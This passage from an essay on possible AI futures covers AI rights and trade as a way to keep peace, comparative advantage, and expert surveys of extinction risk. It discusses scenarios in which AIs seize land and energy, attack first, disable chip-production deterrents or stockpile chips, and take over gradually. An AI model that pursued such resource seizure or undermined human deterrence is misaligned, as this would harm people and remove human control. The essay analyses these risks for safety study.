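Salib and Goldstein add evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But in all these cases, neither side could replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

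### Doubts about AI rights

The count of 1,667 trades assumes that both sides value a distant future trade as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the sides are patient enough. If each trade counts for 0.05% less than the one before, they need about 3,600 trades. If each counts for 0.1% less, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. The discount could reflect doubt as well as impatience. An AI that expects a new government to cancel its rights would give little weight to trades after the next election.

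Trust is a second difficulty. Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, a side that expects to be attacked should attack first, because it would otherwise get nothing. Each side should therefore trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to trade too. That likelihood must exceed about 99.9% if trade is worth 5,001, 50% if it is worth 6,000, and about 17% if it is worth 10,000.

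Salib and Goldstein want to build this trust early. If people grant rights while AIs are still weak, they show that they mean it by giving up profits they could have taken by force. People may worry that they could not take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein answer that after a failed AI uprising, people would probably unite against the AIs, and the rights would not stop them. This answer may reassure people, but it should worry an AI, because rights that people can cancel after a fright offer little security, and one AI's crime could lead to all the others losing their property.

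Rights could also make AIs more dangerous. An AI that earns money can buy computing power or influence, and might fight later from a much stronger position. Salib and Goldstein concede this but argue that without rights, conflict with moderately powerful AIs is almost certain anyway. Their conclusion that rights are safer on balance depends on this claim. If most such AIs would have kept working peacefully for their owners, giving them property would only add risk.

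To limit this danger, they would make AIs' rights conditional on certain duties. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to record how it used its computing power. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules, since it would now have something to lose. They also oppose rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because an AI that could copy itself freely could soon outnumber humanity, and people couldn't judge the strength of one that could hide its work. They make no strong prediction about voting rights, although Goldstein's own paper suggests AI citizenship or a democratic AI state as ways to reduce the risk of war.

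Fines work best on a party that can't easily avoid paying its debts. If an AI had ten copies with the same goals, bankrupting one might do little to deter the others. Salib and Goldstein leave open how the law should distinguish one AI from another.

Companies might also have little reason to build such AIs. A company that spends billions on training a model expects to keep what the model produces. If the model could work for itself, the company might not train it, or might design it never to ask for its rights. People worried about AI might welcome the first result, but the second would defeat the purpose of the law.

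### What people could still sell

Trade keeps the peace only as long as people have something to offer. Even if AIs eventually do every job better than people, trade could continue because of comparative advantage, the principle that each side should do the work that takes it away least from other valuable work.

Suppose a machine run by an AI can design 100 parts or repair 50 servers in an hour, while a person can design one part or repair two servers. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to repair a server it could design two parts, while the person could design only half a part in the time their repair takes. If the AI gives the person one design for each repair, it ends up with one more design than if it had done the repair itself, and the person gets two designs an hour instead of one.

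Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It would have more primes to find however clever it became, so it might still hire people to look after its servers. In principle, this could continue for as long as the AI had more valuable uses for its chips than doing that work itself.

However, comparative advantage does not guarantee that the wage will be enough to live on. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels producing an average of ten watts per square metre on that land would supply 20 kilowatts, enough for roughly a dozen AI chips. An AI could outbid a person for the land if her work was worth less than what those chips could earn. She would gain from every hour she worked for the AI and still be unable to afford food. Similarly, when tractors arrived, farm horses could still pull a plough, but for most farmers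 their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say the result depends on which resource the AIs are short of. If chips are scarce, AIs gain by leaving repairs to people and giving them electricity or medicine in return, since people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is scarce, feeding people uses up what the AIs need most, and AIs would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark."

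They hope that very capable AIs would end an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors. But AIs could also build more chip factories, and then energy or land might become the limit again. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a chip shortage for human survival.

People who own land or power stations could live on rent instead of wages, as in Tegmark's zones. But ownership protects them only if the AIs respect it. An AI that cared only about its own goals would have reason to respect it as long as

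T + W > R

where T is what the AI gains from trading with people, W is what it would cost to take their resources by force, and R is what those resources would be worth to it.

### Trading with ants

In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions the common sceptical argument that AIs won't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Ants could do many useful jobs for tiny amounts of food, such as cleaning narrow pipes, chasing other insects off crops or staying out of people's kitchens. People can't get any of this by force, because dead ants can't work. On her account, the main obstacle to trade is that people can't talk to ants, whereas AIs can talk to people.

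Grace is right that superior strength doesn't make trade pointless. In the formula, T can be large even when W is close to zero. But people would stop hiring ants if they could build an ant-sized robot that did the work better and used less energy. Human workers could face the same competition from robots.

Trade with AIs might not protect everyone. AIs might deal fairly with a few thousand skilled people and have no use for anybody else. Similarly, a builder who hired ants to seal cracks would still pour concrete over a nest that was in the way, unless the ants in it were worth more than the house.

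### A little sunlight

People might survive because they need so little. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave that light to humanity and lose almost nothing.

Yudkowsky rejected the hope that superintelligences would leave Earth its small share of the Sun's energy in his 2024 essay *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. He compares sparing that sunlight to a billionaire giving away $77, which is about the same share of a $170 billion fortune. Billionaires don't give $77 to everyone who asks, although they would never miss it. If an AI always has a use for more energy, it has a use for Earth's share too.

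Earth also receives more than 8,000 times as much power as humanity now uses, so the amount is tiny only in comparison with the Sun's total output. An AI would have to face extraordinary losses in a war before avoiding it was worth giving up that much energy forever. In the formula, people could offer almost nothing for T or W, and R would be enormous.

The usual reply is that the AI would need to care about people only very slightly. If it valued human survival even a billionth as much as everything else it wanted, it would leave people their sunlight, much as people set aside land for nature reserves. It is hard to train an AI to have exactly the right values, but much easier for it to keep a slight concern for people from the human writing it learned from.

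But an AI with only a faint concern for people might care about the wrong thing. It might keep a small number of them in comfort and use the rest of the planet for other purposes. Many nature reserves are small, and the animals have no say in their boundaries.

The sunlight argument also leaves out the most dangerous period. Before AIs had built much in space, Earth's land and power stations would be nearly all the resources they could reach. Leaving these to people would then mean giving up a large share of the AIs' resources instead of a billionth. AIs that cared only slightly about people might take what they needed at that stage, and there might be nobody left by the time the AIs had plenty to spare.

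Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to an AI with an unlimited goal, and much less to one that can finish what it set out to do, like Wintermute. Nobody can yet say which kind developers will build, and an AI with many goals would want all the sunlight if even one of them were unlimited.

### What could keep the realms separate

Separate realms could last as long as AIs had more to lose than to gain by taking over the human realm. Four things could make this the case, some for longer than others.

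A balance of power discourages conquest because the attacker would lose a lot. It doesn't require people to be as strong as AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs far more than people. But AIs would look for ways to disable it or stockpile chips, so it would deter them less over time. A shifting balance is also dangerous, because the side losing power may attack before it becomes weaker.

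Mutual need can keep peace between humans and AIs without goodwill or a court, but it fades as AIs become self-sufficient, and AIs would probably design the robots that replaced human technicians. While the need lasts, the two sides must also keep dealing with each other, so their realms would be less separate than in *Neuromancer*.

Credible promises can't replace either of these, because the courts that enforce contracts depend on the side that would lose a war. But they can strengthen existing reasons for peace. If each side can see what the other is capable of, power shifts slowly and each deal is small, neither has to risk everything on the other's good faith. Rights for AIs might help with this, but they would do little once AIs no longer gained anything from trade.

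Of the four, only AIs' care for people doesn't have to fade as AIs become stronger. AIs that cared about people would leave them their land and sunlight even if they could take both without losing anything. But AIs that wanted people to be safe and happy might run the human realm for them. For the realms to stay separate, AIs would have to want people to govern themselves, even when they do it badly.

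AIs and humans who simply need each other therefore seem able to stay separate for a few decades, provided neither side gains power too quickly. Permanent separation from AIs much stronger than people would depend on what those AIs value. Developers would have to get those values right before the realms separated, while people could still correct the AIs.

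## How likely experts think each future is

Experts have estimated the probabilities of some of these futures, mainly the worst ones. Most readers also have their own sense of what is likely, often from novels and films. Stories distort that sense in ways psychologists can partly explain.

### Why a good story seems likely

Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the underlying law the conjunction rule. The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one:

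P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

People often break this rule because they judge how likely a description is by how well it fits their picture of the world, and a detailed description can fit better than a bare one. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses an experiment with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although every future that fits its description also fits the first group's. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

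The same applies to stories about AI. Suppose AIs have a 20% chance of escaping human control, a 30% chance of settling in the computer network if they escape, and a 25% chance of leaving people alone if they settle there. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5%. A novel with this plot may still seem more believable than the statement that AIs will escape human control, even though the statement is more than 13 times as likely to be true.

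The rule only compares a story with a less detailed version of itself, so it doesn't imply that *Neuromancer* is less likely than *The Terminator*. The separate realms future is more likely than any one novel about it. If it could come about in eight mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1.5%, its total probability would be 12%.

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objects to using such stories even as a starting point, because writers invented and selected the events to make good fiction.

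Fiction probably makes war with robots seem too likely compared with sudden extinction or gradual divergence, because most plots need a lasting conflict and human characters whose choices matter. An AI that kills everyone in an afternoon leaves no heroes, and a company that transfers its contracts to AIs over 20 years gives human characters little to do. It is harder to judge whether fiction makes separate realms seem more or less likely than they are. *Neuromancer* ends quietly, but only after a burglary that needs Case and Molly, and a real separation might not need any particular person.

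### The scenario survey of 2021

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked specialists which paths to disaster they found most likely. In August 2020 the survey went to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divided the probability among several explanations.

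Three of the explanations involved AI takeover. In the first, a superintelligent AI quickly overpowers humanity, as Bostrom feared. The other two come from an essay by Paul Christiano. In one, people slowly lose control as AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want. In the other, AIs that seek influence cooperate until a crisis lets them take over. Respondents could also choose a war among humans that AI made worse, deliberate misuse of AI, or "other".

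Respondents gave the takeover scenarios about half of the probability in total, war and misuse 26%, and "other" 25%. At least a few of the "other" answers described variations on takeover. Respondents had to assume that AI would cause a catastrophe, so these figures are not the overall chances of each scenario. For someone who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the 26% for war and misuse implies an overall chance of 2.6%.

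Clarke and colleagues asked only about catastrophes, so their named scenarios did not include separate realms. They also did not offer a war between humans and machines as a separate choice. But their slow takeover scenario closely resembles gradual disempowerment, so specialists were already taking that possibility seriously in 2020.

The scenarios in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* could overlap, and the paper advises taking its results "with a grain of salt." The respondents mostly studied AI risk for a living, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

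### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveys a much wider population. It published its latest results in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them.

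The main survey question is how likely future AI advances are to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

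The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean is higher than the median because some people give very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. That study put the same question to 241 language models. Their estimate of 10% matches the researchers' latest median, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written about the subject.

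Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar answers that year. This shows that small changes in wording matter little, but it doesn't show what researchers would say if nobody brought up extinction. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. But someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other problems, as Portfolio points out. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping to spread false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

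The result also depends on who answers. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question beforehand was between 40 and 60%, but these people had chosen to attend. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in philosophy and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%.

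AI Impacts probably surveys too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where it finds respondents. Some insiders give higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both spoke in interviews for Palisade Research, which found people largely through its own contacts, so we can't generalize from their answers to their colleagues' views.

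### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) for predictions it can later check. Forecasts in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Even without the most extreme 5% at each end and a few people who answered zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

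In spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, concludes from the institute's polling that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

Readers can easily misunderstand such numbers. Members of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected, on average, that 23% of the panel would say the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of that scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of their colleagues to call it rapid.

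The word "catastrophe" can also mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks each a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a hurricane like Katrina would meet the financial threshold.

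One of those experts worried about linking 100 or 200 agents across continents, because nobody would know what the agents were doing. The panel met in late 2025, months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a low estimate leaves open

The table compares the questions with the four futures and with gradual divergence. The entries are interpretations of the questions' wording, which respondents may have understood differently.

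| | AI Impacts: extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Forecasting Research Institute: at least 10% of people killed | Clarke and colleagues: paths to an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doomsday** | Counts | Counts if enough people die | Mainly the takeover scenarios |
| **Physical war** | Counts only if people lose permanently | Counts if it is deadly enough | No option of its own |
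| **Internet takeover** | Probably does not count | Counts only if mass deaths follow | No option of its own |
| **Separate realms** | Depends on how much influence people keep | Does not count | No option of its own |
| **Gradual divergence** | Counts if the loss is severe and permanent | Does not count unless mass deaths follow | The slow takeover scenario |

Someone who answers 10% to the AI Impacts question still has 90% to divide among very different futures. Cappelen and Goldstein, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, because of technical barriers or because people ban the research. If it does, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

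The separate-realms future falls mainly among those in which AIs have no reason to destroy humanity. The future in the Culture novels, with its AI Minds, falls in the same group, so an estimate of humanity's chance of survival doesn't distinguish between the two.

Researchers who think extinction is unlikely may also think separate realms are unlikely. A researcher who expects AI to remain a tool might put extinction at 1% and separate realms at zero, while one who expects AIs to become powerful and independent might put extinction at 40% and separate realms at 20%.

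The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) comes closer to addressing who would hold power in a survivable future. The council asked foreign policy experts to predict how AI abilities would be distributed in 2035 and what institutions would govern them. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace and that AI laboratories were already gaining power relative to the public sector. This shift of power is between groups of people, but it could make gradual divergence easier if the laboratories then delegated their decisions to AI. The survey gives no probability for that.

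### The forecasters' record

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but most forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, and Todd did too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

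The AI Impacts surveys changed in the same direction. Researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. But when asked in the 2024 survey about automating every occupation, they said 2098. Different definitions may explain part of this 56-year gap, but the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. Answers about extinction deserve no more confidence than these answers about technology, which vary this much with the wording of the question.

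The superforecasters' mistake only partly undermines their low estimates of extinction risk. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of AI far more capable than people this century, and a 5% chance that such AI would cause extinction. The combined estimate is 1%. If the first number should have been 80%, the corrected estimate is 4%. Evidence about the speed of progress can correct the first number, but it doesn't help much with the second, which depends on the AIs' goals and whether people can stop them.

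The incidents and pauses of 2026 are more directly relevant to that second number. The researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey answered 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face, so their 10% reflects neither the attack nor the companies' response to it.
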